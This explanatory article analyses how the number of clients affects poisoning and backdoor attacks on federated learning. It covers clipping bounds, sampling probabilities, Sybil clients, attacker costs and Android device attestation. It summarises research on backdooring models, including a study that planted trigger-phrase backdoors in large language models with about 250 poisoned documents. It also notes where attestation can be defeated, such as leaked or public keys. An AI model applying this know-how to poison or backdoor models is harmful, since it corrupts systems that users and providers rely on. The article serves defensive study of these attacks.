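# How the number of clients affects the security of federated learning, and how malicious clients stay hidden

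## How federated learning works and where it can be attacked

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay spread across many devices or organisations. A central service sends the model to each participant, which improves it on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes. Researchers at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones without copying it to a data centre. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes production systems at Google, Apple and Meta. Hospitals, banks and drug companies have also adopted federated learning for records that they cannot pool for legal or commercial reasons.

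The participants are called clients, and the central service is called the server. A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a client's update is a list of proposed changes to them. The server never sees the data behind an update, so it cannot directly check whether the client computed the update honestly. The number of clients therefore matters for security as well as engineering.

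### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides each round into five steps. The server first picks a sample of n clients from the population of N that could take part. A phone is usually eligible only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi, so that its owner doesn't notice the training. The server then sends each chosen client the current parameters and a training program. The client runs the program on its own data, typically using stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors. It sends back an update, which is the difference between its final parameters and the ones it received. Once enough clients have reported, the server drops the stragglers, combines the updates and changes the shared model. The next round starts from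 the changed model with a new sample. A typical phone model needs 500 to 10,000 rounds.

Write w(t) for the parameters at the start of round t, u₁ to uₙ for the updates of the n clients, and d₁ to dₙ for the number of training examples each client has. Then

w(t+1) = w(t) + η · (d₁u₁ + d₂u₂ + … + dₙuₙ) / (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

The fraction is a weighted mean, in which a client with twice as many examples gets twice the weight. The factor η (eta) is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the model moves in the direction of that mean. In the original algorithm, by McMahan and colleagues, the server averages the clients' trained models, which is equivalent to adding the average of their changes with η set to 1. Many later systems use a more elaborate optimiser on the server, as Daly and colleagues explain, but they still feed it an aggregate of the clients' updates.

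Suppose three clients train a model with a single parameter, currently 2.0. Client A has 100 examples and sends an update of +0.3, client B has 100 and sends +0.5, and client C has 200 and sends −0.1. The weighted mean is (30 + 50 − 20) / 400 = 0.15, so with η = 1 the parameter moves to 2.15.

If C sends −10 instead of −0.1, the mean becomes (30 + 50 − 2,000) / 400 = −4.8 and the parameter falls to −2.8. C can override the other two clients because the formula doesn't limit the size of an update. C could also do this less conspicuously by keeping its update at −0.1 but reporting 20,000 examples instead of its actual 200. The mean is then about −0.095, close to C's own update. If the server doesn't verify the count, a dishonest client can control its weight as well as its update.

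### Phones and institutions

Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-device federated learning, which runs on consumer devices, from cross-silo federated learning, which runs among organisations. The two differ in almost every property that affects security.

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Population (N) | Up to about 10 billion devices | Typically 2 to 100 organisations |
| Sample (n) | About 50 to 5,000 per round | Normally every client, every round |
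| Reliability | 5% or more of the sample drops out mid-round | Clients almost always available |
| Identity | Server cannot address a particular client | Server knows each client by name |
| Contracts | At most an app's terms of use | Negotiated agreements |

These numbers are order-of-magnitude estimates from 2019, and the limits of each range are approximate. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021), for instance, allows for hundreds of organisations in the cross-silo case.

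Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, shows how large cross-device federated learning can be. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese language model that Google trained over 38 days, in 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each. About 35.5 million phones were available at some point. Of these, 8.5 million contributed, 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished one. Google has since built a system in which phones upload encrypted training data and secure hardware on the server does the training, so the round described above fits its older system better than its newest.

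Cross-silo projects are much smaller. Four American cancer centres are testing eight pilot projects in the Cancer AI Alliance, according to Fred Hutch (2026), one of its members. One project is building a model to predict which patients need early radiation for cancer that has spread to the bones. Each participating centre trains the model on roughly 70% of its de-identified data behind its own firewall and keeps the rest for testing. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* links nine drug companies. Five of them jointly fine-tuned OpenFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, on more than 20,000 private structures in under ten weeks.

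Organisations of this kind know one another and sign agreements. Apheris, which supplies the software, has its members settle ownership by contract. The US National Cancer Institute funds four centres in its own network in 2026, and NCI's *Federated Learning* describes a member agreement, a transactional agreement and a set of bylaws still in draft. Unlike an anonymous phone, a hospital that cheated could be identified and would have something to lose. But a contract doesn't stop an intruder who has broken into the hospital's computers from sending updates in its name.

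Cross-silo research can depend on the assumption that participants are honest. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026), a study by NVIDIA, three large banks and a security company, simulated five banks with synthetic payments. Federated training raised the average F1 score, which combines the share of frauds a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right, from 0.643 to 0.903. The researchers state that they assumed all five banks were honest and did not test poisoning. Much of the gain came from fraud types that a bank had never seen in its own data. This is a security concern because a bank with no examples of a fraud type is poorly placed to check what the model has learned about it from the other banks.

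### Where an attacker can stand

An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can enter, influence or read from a system. McMahan and colleagues argued in 2016 that federated learning can shrink this surface from the device and the cloud to the device alone. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) write in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* that federated learning introduces new attack surfaces. Both claims can be true because the 2016 argument concerns theft of raw data, which are no longer stored centrally, while the survey also covers interference with training, which now happens on machines that the server's operator does not run.

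An attacker who owns a client device or takes one over controls its local data, training program, reported number of examples and update. The attacker also sees the model under attack, since every chosen client receives the current version.

An attacker can also sit between the client and the server. Li and colleagues call this attacker a "middleman", who can replace or tamper with messages in either direction and read them if the encryption fails.

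The last position an attacker can hold is the server itself, either by operating it or by breaking into it. Whoever controls the server picks the clients, receives their updates and writes the next model. Many privacy protections assume a milder case, the "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol while its operator studies everything that arrives. McMahan and colleagues point out that for a simple model with one parameter per word, the non-zero entries of an update can show exactly which words a user has entered. Sums of many updates to a dense neural network are harder to interpret. This is one reason for secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

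### Poisoning

Poisoning means corrupting the shared model through the updates clients send. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training data and lets the training program run as intended. For example, someone might label every cat photo "dog", and their phone would then correctly compute an update from false data. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update directly. Client A in the example above could compute +0.3 and send −0.3. Li and colleagues list this reversal among the simplest attacks, along with sending random values and setting part of the update to zero.

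Model poisoning is at least as powerful as data poisoning, because an attacker who can send any update can send the one that false data would have produced. The attacker may also be able to send updates that no dataset could produce. But data poisoning requires less access. It works on a phone with unmodified hardware and software, and an attacker targeting a keyboard model may only need to type misleading text.

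Attackers also differ in what they want. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy in general, so that a poisoned keyboard suggests bad words to everybody. Hasan (2023), in *Security and Privacy Issues of Federated Learning*, shows the effect in a system of 15 clients, where the malicious ones upload either the opposite of their true values or random numbers between −1 and 1. Performance gets worse as their number rises, until training fails. (Hasan presents this under data poisoning, but clients that upload invented parameters are doing model poisoning.)

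A backdoor makes the model misbehave only on inputs the attacker chooses. Hasan gives the example of a street-sign detector for self-driving cars that works well except when a stop sign has a particular sticker, which makes the detector mistake it for a speed-limit sign. Attackers can use both methods of poisoning for either aim.

Avent and colleagues describe how a phone model usually launches. It goes through manual quality checks, then live tests against the previous version on some devices, then a staged rollout. This process has a fair chance of revealing a general loss of accuracy, but it is unlikely to reveal a backdoor unless a tester happens to try the sticker that triggers it.

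Either one is hard to catch earlier, from the updates themselves, because honest clients' updates also vary. A, B and C sent different numbers before anybody cheated, simply because their data differed. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, reports that attackers can exploit this variation, called heterogeneity, to manipulate the shared model.

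### What clipping guarantees

The attack in which C sent −10 worked because the server accepted an update of any size. Norm clipping removes that freedom. The server fixes a maximum length S and scales down whatever exceeds it:

clip(u) = u · min(1, S / ‖u‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of the update, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With S = 1, the update (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Clipping keeps the update's direction and leaves updates shorter than S unchanged. It limits an attacker, and Avent and colleagues also mention it as an ingredient of differential privacy, a formal guarantee that the finished model reveals little about any one client.

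How much it limits the attacker follows in two lines. Suppose m of the n clients in a round are malicious and the server takes a plain, unweighted average. The malicious clients' part of that average is the sum of their clipped updates divided by n. A sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, and each length is at most S, so

‖malicious part of the average‖ ≤ mS/n

The attackers reach the limit when all m updates have length S and point the same way. In the example, with S = 0.5 and an unweighted average, C's −10 becomes −0.5 and the average is (0.3 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 3 = 0.1. If C had sent zero, the average would have been about 0.267. The difference is about 0.167, which equals the limit of 1 × 0.5 / 3.

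The bound measures the shift against a round in which the malicious clients sent only zeros. Measured against a round in which they sent honest updates, the shift can be twice as large, because the honest updates might have pointed the opposite way. The bound covers a single round and assumes a server learning rate of 1; with a learning rate of η, the model moves η times as far. It also requires that someone other than the attacker enforce the clipping and, for the weighted mean, that clients cannot inflate their own example counts. Under these conditions, it holds for every possible malicious update. The usual robust aggregation rules, such as taking a median instead of the mean, cannot offer such a bound without further assumptions about the honest clients. However, the bound limits only how far an attacker can push the model, and a small push in a well-chosen direction may be enough for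 a backdoor.

### The claim that more clients mean more exposure

Writers on federated learning often treat a large number of clients as a weakness in itself. In a survey, Hasan says that model poisoning can potentially be more effective in larger systems with more clients. Hasan also says that when updates come from a large group, at least one client is quite likely to poison them. The first claim is about how much damage an attack does and the second is about the chance that an attacker is present, so the second could be true even if the first is false. Hasan derives neither claim, and the experiment with 15 clients varies only the number of malicious clients, keeping the total fixed.

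## What grows and what shrinks as clients are added

Hasan's two claims involve three separate quantities. The chance that at least one client is malicious rises with the total number of clients. How often an attacker takes part in training depends on the share of clients it controls and on how many clients the server samples. The weight of each update falls as the server samples more clients. Whether extra clients help or hurt security depends on how these quantities combine, which depends on the rule the server uses to merge updates.

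### The chance that an attacker is present

Suppose an attacker compromises each client with the same probability p, independently of the others. All N clients are honest with probability (1 − p)^N, so

P(at least one compromised client) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.01%, the chance of at least one malicious client is about 1% for 100 clients, 63% for 10,000 and more than 99.99% for 100,000. A keyboard with millions of users will almost certainly have some malicious clients, so Hasan is right that a large group probably contains at least one.

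The expected fraction of compromised clients, however, is p at every size. Adding clients changes only how far the actual fraction is likely to be from p. If each hospital in a network has a 1% chance of being compromised, a network of 10 has a 9.6% chance of at least one compromised hospital, which is enough to make up a tenth of the network. A network of 100 has a 63% chance of at least one, but the chance that at least a tenth of its hospitals are compromised is less than one in ten million. The larger network is therefore more dangerous if a single compromised client can do the damage, but far safer if the damage takes a tenth of the clients.

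This comparison holds only if the break-ins are independent. One intruder could compromise a hundred hospitals that run the same unpatched software, and a hidden flaw in a popular app could expose millions of phones at once. In either case, the extra clients would provide no protection.

### How often the server picks an attacker

A compromised hospital in a cross-silo system can attack in every round, but a compromised phone has to wait until the server picks it. If an attacker controls K of the N clients and the server picks n at random, the number of attackers in the round follows a hypergeometric distribution, as Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, point out. This is the distribution for drawing coloured balls from an urn without putting them back:

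P(k attackers in the sample) = C(K, k) · C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The average number of attackers in the sample is nK/N, or nM, where M is the compromised fraction. When the sample is a tiny part of the population, the chance of at least one attacker is close to 1 − (1 − M)^n, which depends on N only through M.

With n = 300 clients per round and M = 0.01% of clients malicious, a round contains 0.03 attackers on average. About 3% of rounds contain at least one attacker, or about 89 rounds out of 3,000. Google's Japanese keyboard model used 6,500 phones per round for 3,000 rounds. At the same M, about 48% of those rounds, or 1,430, would contain at least one attacker.

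The larger sample lets attackers in 16 times as often, but each of their updates counts for much less. In an unweighted average, one client has a weight of 1/300 in the smaller sample and 1/6,500 in the larger. The attackers' expected weight in a round is their expected number times the weight of each:

nM × 1/n = M

The sample size cancels out. If the server also clips every update to length S and uses a learning rate of 1, the attackers' pushes over T rounds add up to at most TMS on average. For 3,000 rounds at M = 0.01%, that limit is 0.3S. A larger sample makes the pushes more frequent but weaker, so the total stays the same.

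The calculation assumes equal weights. If the server weights clients by their number of examples, as Sun and colleagues do, an attacker that reports more examples than average gets a larger share than M.

### A fixed number of devices or a fixed fraction

The population size therefore matters mainly through M, and its effect depends on what limits the attacker. An attacker who buys 100 phones still has only 100 when more people join. One who spreads malware through a popular app may capture a steady fraction of users, and so gains devices as the system grows. The table compares these two attackers for samples of 300.

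| Population (N) | Share held by 100 devices | Rounds with an attacker | Devices in a 0.01% share | Rounds with an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 95% | 1 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 26% | 10 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 3% | 100 | 3% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.3% | 1,000 | 3% |

Adding clients helps defend against an attacker who buys phones. It doesn't change how much an attacker who spreads malware can affect the training, although that attacker has to control more devices to keep the same share of clients.

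Adding clients protects the system by making the server less likely to pick a given attacker, but it doesn't dilute the attacker's update if the server does pick it. Sun and colleagues note that a realistic phone system may have 10 million users or more, while the sample typically stays at 100 to 1,000 clients per round. Because the sample size stays the same, an attacker in the sample has the same weight in a population of 10 million as in one of 10,000.

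### Backdoors with fewer attackers

Sun and colleagues tested how well a backdoor works when the attacker controls fewer clients. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, about 100 images each, and sampled 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s and to classify everything else correctly.

Each malicious client multiplied its update to overcome the averaging. With 30 equally weighted clients and a server learning rate of 1, multiplying by 30 cancels the server's division by 30. A single attacker can then replace the shared model with its own if the honest clients' updates are small, as they are once the model is nearly trained.

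The researchers compared an attacker with 3.3% of the clients (about 112), which averages one malicious client per round, and an attacker with 0.33% (about 11), which averages one every ten rounds. The backdoor's success depended largely on the fraction of clients that were malicious, and the attack got weaker once that fraction fell below 1%. One reason is that the experiment gave some honest clients correctly labelled 7s from the targeted writers, so those clients could repair some of the damage. The backdoor was also harder to plant when the attacker targeted more writers.

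Clipping helped considerably, even against an attacker who knew the limit and appeared in every round. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy on the main task. A limit of 5 was too loose by itself, but adding a little random noise to the model partly made up for this. With 30 clients, one attacker can move the average by at most 3/30, or 0.1, under a limit of 3 and by at most 0.17 under a limit of 5, so the margin between safe and unsafe was quite narrow. Sun and colleagues warn that an attacker who designed the worst possible update within the limit might do better than theirs.

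The population stayed at 3,383 clients, so cutting the fraction of attackers tenfold also cut their number tenfold. The experiment therefore can't show whether the fraction or the number mattered.

### Untargeted attacks on thousands of clients

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that most research on poisoning has assumed an impossible attacker. Earlier studies of untargeted attacks typically simulated 50 to 100 clients and let the attacker control 20% to 50% of them. To control 25% of the clients of an app like Gboard, which has about a billion installations, an attacker would need 250 million phones.

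They propose much lower limits for phone systems. They allow the attacker up to 0.1% of clients for data poisoning but only 0.01% for model poisoning, because model poisoning requires more access to each device. These limits come from surveys of the field and discussions among experts, and nobody has checked them against a count of compromised phones. Even the lower limit would give an attacker 100,000 phones in a system of a billion.

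The researchers then attacked three simulated systems: FEMNIST (handwritten characters, 34,000 clients), Purchase (shopping records, 5,000 clients) and CIFAR10 (small photographs, 1,000 clients). The server sampled 50 clients per round for FEMNIST and 25 for each of the other two.

Plain averaging, with no clipping, lost less accuracy under attack than earlier work had predicted. The size of the loss on FEMNIST is unclear because the paper gives conflicting figures. Its introduction reports a loss of 2 percentage points for data poisoning at the 0.1% limit and 10 points for model poisoning at 0.01%. Its results section gives about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning, which reverses the order. For CIFAR10 the introduction reports losses of 1.5 and 3.7 points.

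Even 10 points is surprisingly little. The model-poisoning attack multiplies its update by an enormous number, such as 10²⁰, and Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves say that one such update is enough to poison an unclipped average completely. The set-up probably explains much of the gap. With M = 0.01%, a FEMNIST run of 500 rounds with 50 clients each includes only two or three malicious updates, and the first one arrives after about 200 rounds on average. The researchers also scored each run by the best accuracy it reached in any round. A model that learned well for 200 rounds and then collapsed would still get a good score. (In the CIFAR10 system, 0.01% of the clients is a tenth of a client, which can represent a small chance of an attack but not an actual attacker.)

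The results for servers with a defence are more convincing. The researchers tested norm clipping, the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, and Multi-Krum, which keeps only updates that lie close to one another. Within the proposed limits, no attack reduced accuracy by more than 1 point on any of the three datasets. Even when attackers controlled 1% of the clients, the drop stayed below 1 point in most settings. The researchers also ran a model-poisoning attack for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious, ten times their proposed limit. Accuracy did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than 5 points with norm clipping. Capping the number of examples each client may use also worked against data poisoning, because an attacker needs a lot of false data to produce a large update.

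Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the number of clients and saw no clear pattern, but they kept the total amount of data fixed. For CIFAR10, each client had 50 images when there were 1,000 clients and 10 when there were 5,000. A real system that gains users also gains data, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a larger population.

For cross-silo systems, they simulated 50 organisations and let the attacker corrupt some of the customers who supply the data. This had a negligible effect, even with plain averaging. They did not test model poisoning by an organisation, which they consider impractical because the organisations sign contracts and maintain their systems professionally. If one of the 50 were hacked, it would make up 2% of the sample in every round, 200 times the limit they set for phones.

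### Whether to sample more clients or fewer

Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the number of clients per round with M at 1% and found no noticeable effect on most attacks, as expected from the cancelling of n. The exception was model poisoning against an unclipped average, which became more damaging with larger samples.

The calculation doesn't hold in that case because the attacker can multiply its update by n, or by far more, to cancel the division. The attack then depends only on whether the sample contains an attacker. With M at 1%, the chance of that rises from 22% for a sample of 25 to 40% for a sample of 50. With samples of 6,500, even an attacker with 0.01% of clients would appear in the first two or three rounds on average. The finding that plain averaging survives realistic attacks therefore can't be extended to systems that sample thousands of clients without clipping. Hasan's other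 claim, that model poisoning can be more effective in larger systems, is correct in this setting.

Robust aggregation, by contrast, can fail when the server samples too few clients. The trimmed mean and similar rules work only while the share of attackers in the sample stays below a set limit, which must be less than half. A small sample can exceed that limit by chance, even if attackers are a small minority of all clients. If the server samples only one client per round, any attacker it picks has complete control over that round's update.

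Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculate how large a sample prevents this. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for clients that may send anything at all.) Let a be the share of attackers that the rule can tolerate, T the number of rounds and q the required probability that no round exceeds a. For M below a and a below one half, it is enough that

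n ≥ ln(T / (1 − q)) / D(a, M)

where

D(a, M) = a · ln(a/M) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − M))

D measures how different the two fractions are. The further the tolerated fraction is above the true one, the larger D is and the smaller the sample can be.

Suppose attackers control 10% of the population, the rule tolerates 40%, and the server wants 99% confidence over 1,000 rounds. Then D(0.4, 0.1) = 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.555 − 0.243 = 0.311. The numerator is ln(1,000/0.01) ≈ 11.51, and 11.51/0.311 is about 37. A sample of about 37 clients is enough whether the population is a thousand or a billion. Opinion polls work in the same way, since their accuracy depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country. (In a population smaller than 37, the server can simply use everyone.)

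The required sample depends much more on the fraction of clients compromised than on the length of training. Training for ten times as many rounds raises it only from 37 clients to 45, but it rises from 10 clients when attackers control 1% of the population to about 510 when they control 30%.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller sample may also work. Allouah and colleagues tested this with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, over 500 rounds of training on FEMNIST. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients. Their formula gives a smallest safe sample of 57 at 99% confidence, about twice the threshold seen in the test. They also prove that no method that picks clients uniformly at random can reduce the formula's minimum by more than a constant factor.

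A large enough sample keeps the attackers in the minority, but it doesn't make them harmless. In the analysis by Allouah and colleagues, part of the error remains however long training lasts. With a good aggregation rule it is proportional to

a · (σ²/K + ζ²)

where σ² is the random noise in each client's training steps, K is here the number of steps a client takes per round, and ζ² measures heterogeneity. A larger sample helps at first, because the server can set a closer to the true fraction M without risking a bad round. After that the returns diminish. With 1,000 clients, 20% of them malicious, sampling about a fifth of the population already brings the error to within a constant factor of the best possible. Adding more clients beyond that point can't remove an error that comes from the attackers' share.

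### How large a share an attacker could hold

Most of these calculations are reassuring if M is 0.01% and alarming if it is 20%. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) explicitly rejects the conclusion that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems, arguing that malware could infect a substantial fraction of phones and poison training from each one separately. In the XFED attack, every infected device computes an honest update and then pushes it backwards by an amount that looks normal. The devices don't need to communicate with each other, so the attacker doesn't have to run a network that somebody might detect.

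One experiment simulated 10,000 clients using the Purchase data and sampled 1% of them per round. With 20% of the clients malicious, accuracy under plain averaging fell 71 points from 75%. The loss was 40 points with Multi-Krum and 61 with the trimmed mean. Only FLTrust, a defence in which the server compares updates with one computed on its own small set of trusted data, kept the loss to about 3 points. The main experiments also included a system of 50,000 clients, with 500 sampled per round, where the attack again beat most defences.

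This shows that a large population and a small sample don't protect against an attacker who controls a fifth of the clients. Mouri and colleagues tested only fractions from 1% to 30%, so their results don't refute those of Shejwalkar and colleagues at 0.01% or 0.1%. Their standard setting is 2,000 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for model poisoning. At 5%, the loss under one defence, SignGuard, had dropped from about 73 points to 22. They also didn't test norm clipping by itself, the simple defence that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend.

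They did use a better measure, the average accuracy over the last tenth of training, which would expose a late collapse. But the main disagreement is about how many devices an attacker can control, which simulations of training can't settle. In a system with a million clients, 20% is 200,000 infected phones. Mouri and colleagues cite past malware campaigns as evidence that silent infection is possible, but they don't show that any campaign has infected a fifth of the clients in a federated system.

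The low limits also depend on Shejwalkar and colleagues' stated assumption that the provider already keeps fake accounts under control. If the provider doesn't, an attacker can create clients instead of capturing them, and M is no longer limited by the number of real phones the attacker has broken into.

Their results also cover only untargeted attacks. They acknowledge that simply mislabelling data can insert a backdoor even when the server uses state-of-the-art defences, but fails as an untargeted attack even on a system with no defence. Planting a backdoor may therefore require a much smaller share of malicious clients.

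### Whether the number matters more than the fraction

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that the fraction is the wrong measure. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained large language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text, as is usual. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, each with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, aiming to make the finished model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

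The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The amount of clean text also made little difference when model size stayed the same, as the researchers found by training the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text.

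They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected the attack's success.

If this carried over directly to federated learning, an attacker with a fixed number of phones would lose nothing as the population grew. But the two kinds of training treat additional data differently. A language model normally reads its whole training set. When the set grows, training gets longer, and the model still sees all 250 poisoned documents. A server that trains on phones does not visit every client. If the number of rounds and the sample size stay the same, the expected number of malicious updates in the whole of training is

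T · n · (attacker's devices) / N

If training runs for 3,000 rounds with 300 clients in each, an attacker with 250 phones would contribute about 225 updates in a population of one million, 23 in a population of 10 million, and two in a population of 100 million. A larger population would therefore hinder this attacker even if success depended entirely on the absolute number of malicious updates.

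The protection disappears if the provider uses its larger population to train for longer or with larger samples. Google's Japanese keyboard model was trained on 19.5 million updates from about 35.5 million available phones. At that rate, 250 average phones would contribute about 137 updates. An attacker could probably contribute more by keeping its phones eligible for training at all hours.

Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor, because their attack needed more poisoned examples in total when they packed many into the same training step. The same could apply to federated learning, where the nearest equivalent of a step is a round, so one attacker in each of ten rounds might achieve more than ten attackers in one round. In line with this, Sun and colleagues found that an attacker who appeared at regular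 intervals did slightly better than one who appeared at random.

The two cases may also differ. The trigger in the language-model experiments was a phrase that rarely appears in ordinary text, so the model could learn little about it from the clean data. The backdoor of Sun and colleagues affected ordinary handwritten 7s, and honest clients had correct examples of these. More honest clients may therefore help against a backdoor that contradicts their data but do little against one with an artificial trigger. Continued training on clean data did slowly weaken one of the language-model backdoors, but how much depended on how the researchers had inserted it.

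Model size may also matter, because larger models learn more from each example, which might offset the extra clean text. Models that run on phones are usually far smaller than 600 million parameters. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects, such as producing gibberish.

A client that poisons the model directly can alter it more freely than a poisoned document can. Without clipping, a single malicious update may be enough to plant a backdoor, which took 250 documents in the language models. Clipping limits the harm each update can do, but Souly and colleagues trained all their models centrally, so we can't tell from their results how many clipped updates a backdoor would need.

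## How one attacker can appear as many clients

A limit such as 0.01% of clients protects a system only if each client costs the attacker something. Suppose a service has N honest clients and anyone can register more for free. An attacker who adds F fake clients then controls the fraction

M = F / (N + F)

and needs F = MN / (1 − M) fake clients to reach a given M. To make up a tenth of a system with 900,000 honest clients, the attacker needs 100,000 registrations. To make up half of any system, it needs as many as there are honest clients. If a program can generate the registrations, even that may be cheap. Security researchers call such fake identities Sybils.

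An attacker with a narrow target may need very few Sybils (fake clients). Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each of which had images of only one digit. They then added Sybils that trained on 1s labelled as 7s. The model misclassified 35.9% of 1s as 7s with one Sybil, and 96.2% with two. Only one honest client had images of 1s, so the two Sybils outnumbered the only client whose data contradicted theirs. Real data are rarely divided so neatly, but even in a large population, only a small group of clients may have data on a particular subject.

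### What a client costs

Shejwalkar and colleagues describe three ways to control many real phones. An attacker can buy them for about $25 each and remove the operating system's restrictions, pay for access to a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or build a botnet by compromising a popular app or a software kit that many apps include. The table shows the calculation for the first option.

| Population (N) | Phones for 0.01% | Cost at $25 each | Phones for 25% | Cost at $25 each |
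|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | $25 | 2,500 | $62,500 |
| 1 million | 100 | $2,500 | 250,000 | $6.25 million |
| 100 million | 10,000 | $250,000 | 25 million | $625 million |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | $2.5 million | 250 million | $6.25 billion |

For an attacker who buys phones, the price of a given share rises in proportion to the population. A quarter of a billion-phone system is out of reach for almost anybody, but 0.01% of it costs less than many companies spend on advertising. (The table counts phones as a share of the existing population. If the attacker's phones come on top of a billion honest ones, a 25% share takes 333 million phones and about $8.3 billion.)

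The $25 covers only the phone. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that the attacker has to evade malware scanners and may need skilled engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app and its training tasks change. They argue that such a team could make more money from stolen passwords, advertising fraud or ransomware. This argument is good for ordinary criminals but weaker for an attacker who cares about the model itself, such as a competitor, who they suggest could gain from even a small loss of accuracy.

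They give no price for renting a botnet. The cost of compromising an app or software kit doesn't rise with each phone, because one break-in can deliver millions of them. But Shejwalkar and colleagues think that anyone able to capture more than a tenth of clients this way, such as an insider at the app's developer, could probably also run the training server, and so wouldn't need to pose as clients.

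Fake clients avoid most of these costs. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) points out that free software can emulate several Android phones at once on an ordinary computer. The attacker fully controls each emulated phone, so they don't have to get past a phone owner's security software. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) likewise ranks fake clients among the attacks that require the least knowledge and ability.

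Fake clients can also be available more often than real ones. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a system built at Google in which the server picks a few hundred phones from perhaps tens of thousands that have just reported themselves ready. If honest phones are eligible for only four hours a day and the attacker's are always ready, each of the attacker's phones is six times as likely to be in the pool. An attacker who controls 0.01% of the population would then control about 0.06% of the sample. The server suggests when each phone should reconnect, but a malicious client can ignore the suggestion.

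### How a phone proves that it is genuine

Providers use device attestation to keep emulators out, and Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* explains how it works on Android. The phone's secure hardware holds a private key that the rest of the phone cannot read. To prove this, the phone sends the app's server a chain of certificates, starting from a root certificate that Google controls, in which each certificate is signed with the key of the one before it. The server checks every signature, confirms that the root is Google's and checks each certificate against Google's revocation list. It then compares the chain's description of the key and phone with what it expects. The server has to do these checks itself, because a phone with a compromised operating system could falsely report that it had passed them.

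If everything matches, the key is in hardware that Google believes to be secure, and the server has verified the state in which the phone started up. An emulator on a laptop has no such key.

Older phones are the weak point. Those that launched with a version of Android before 7.0 typically sign their certificates with a key that appears in Android's public source code, so anyone can forge the certificates. A server must refuse these phones to keep emulators out, which also excludes honest clients. Manufacturers install a secret key in many later phones at the factory, and attackers have sometimes extracted such keys. Google finds leaked keys on social media and elsewhere, and typically revokes them within several days. Until Google revokes a key, anyone who has it can make fake clients look genuine.

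Google is replacing factory keys with keys that phones obtain over the internet. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only this method, and Google can revoke a key on one phone without affecting others. Phones that use the new method moved to a new root certificate between February and April 2026. Bayton's *key attestation root certificate change* warns that a server that wasn't updated in time now rejects most modern Android phones. Such a server would still accept older phones with factory keys, the kind that can leak.

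Most app developers leave certificate checks to Play Integrity, a Google service that returns a verdict on the phone and the app. Android Enterprise Community's *Google Play Integrity API behavioral changes* reports that Google moved all apps to stricter verdicts in May 2025. According to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, every verdict on those devices now requires evidence from the phone's secure hardware, and the strongest verdict also requires a security update from the past year. Google (2024) also announced that it would adjust verdicts when it saw signs of excessive activity or a compromised key, which could expose an attacker who uses one stolen key for thousands of fake clients. Apple's equivalent, App Attest, also relies on a key in the phone's secure hardware, which Apple certifies as belonging to a genuine Apple device running a genuine copy of the app.

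### What attestation leaves unproved

A genuine phone can hold false data. Someone who types misleading text into an unmodified keyboard app will pass every check. Malware that takes over a phone after it has started may also pass, because the certificate describes the phone's state at startup.

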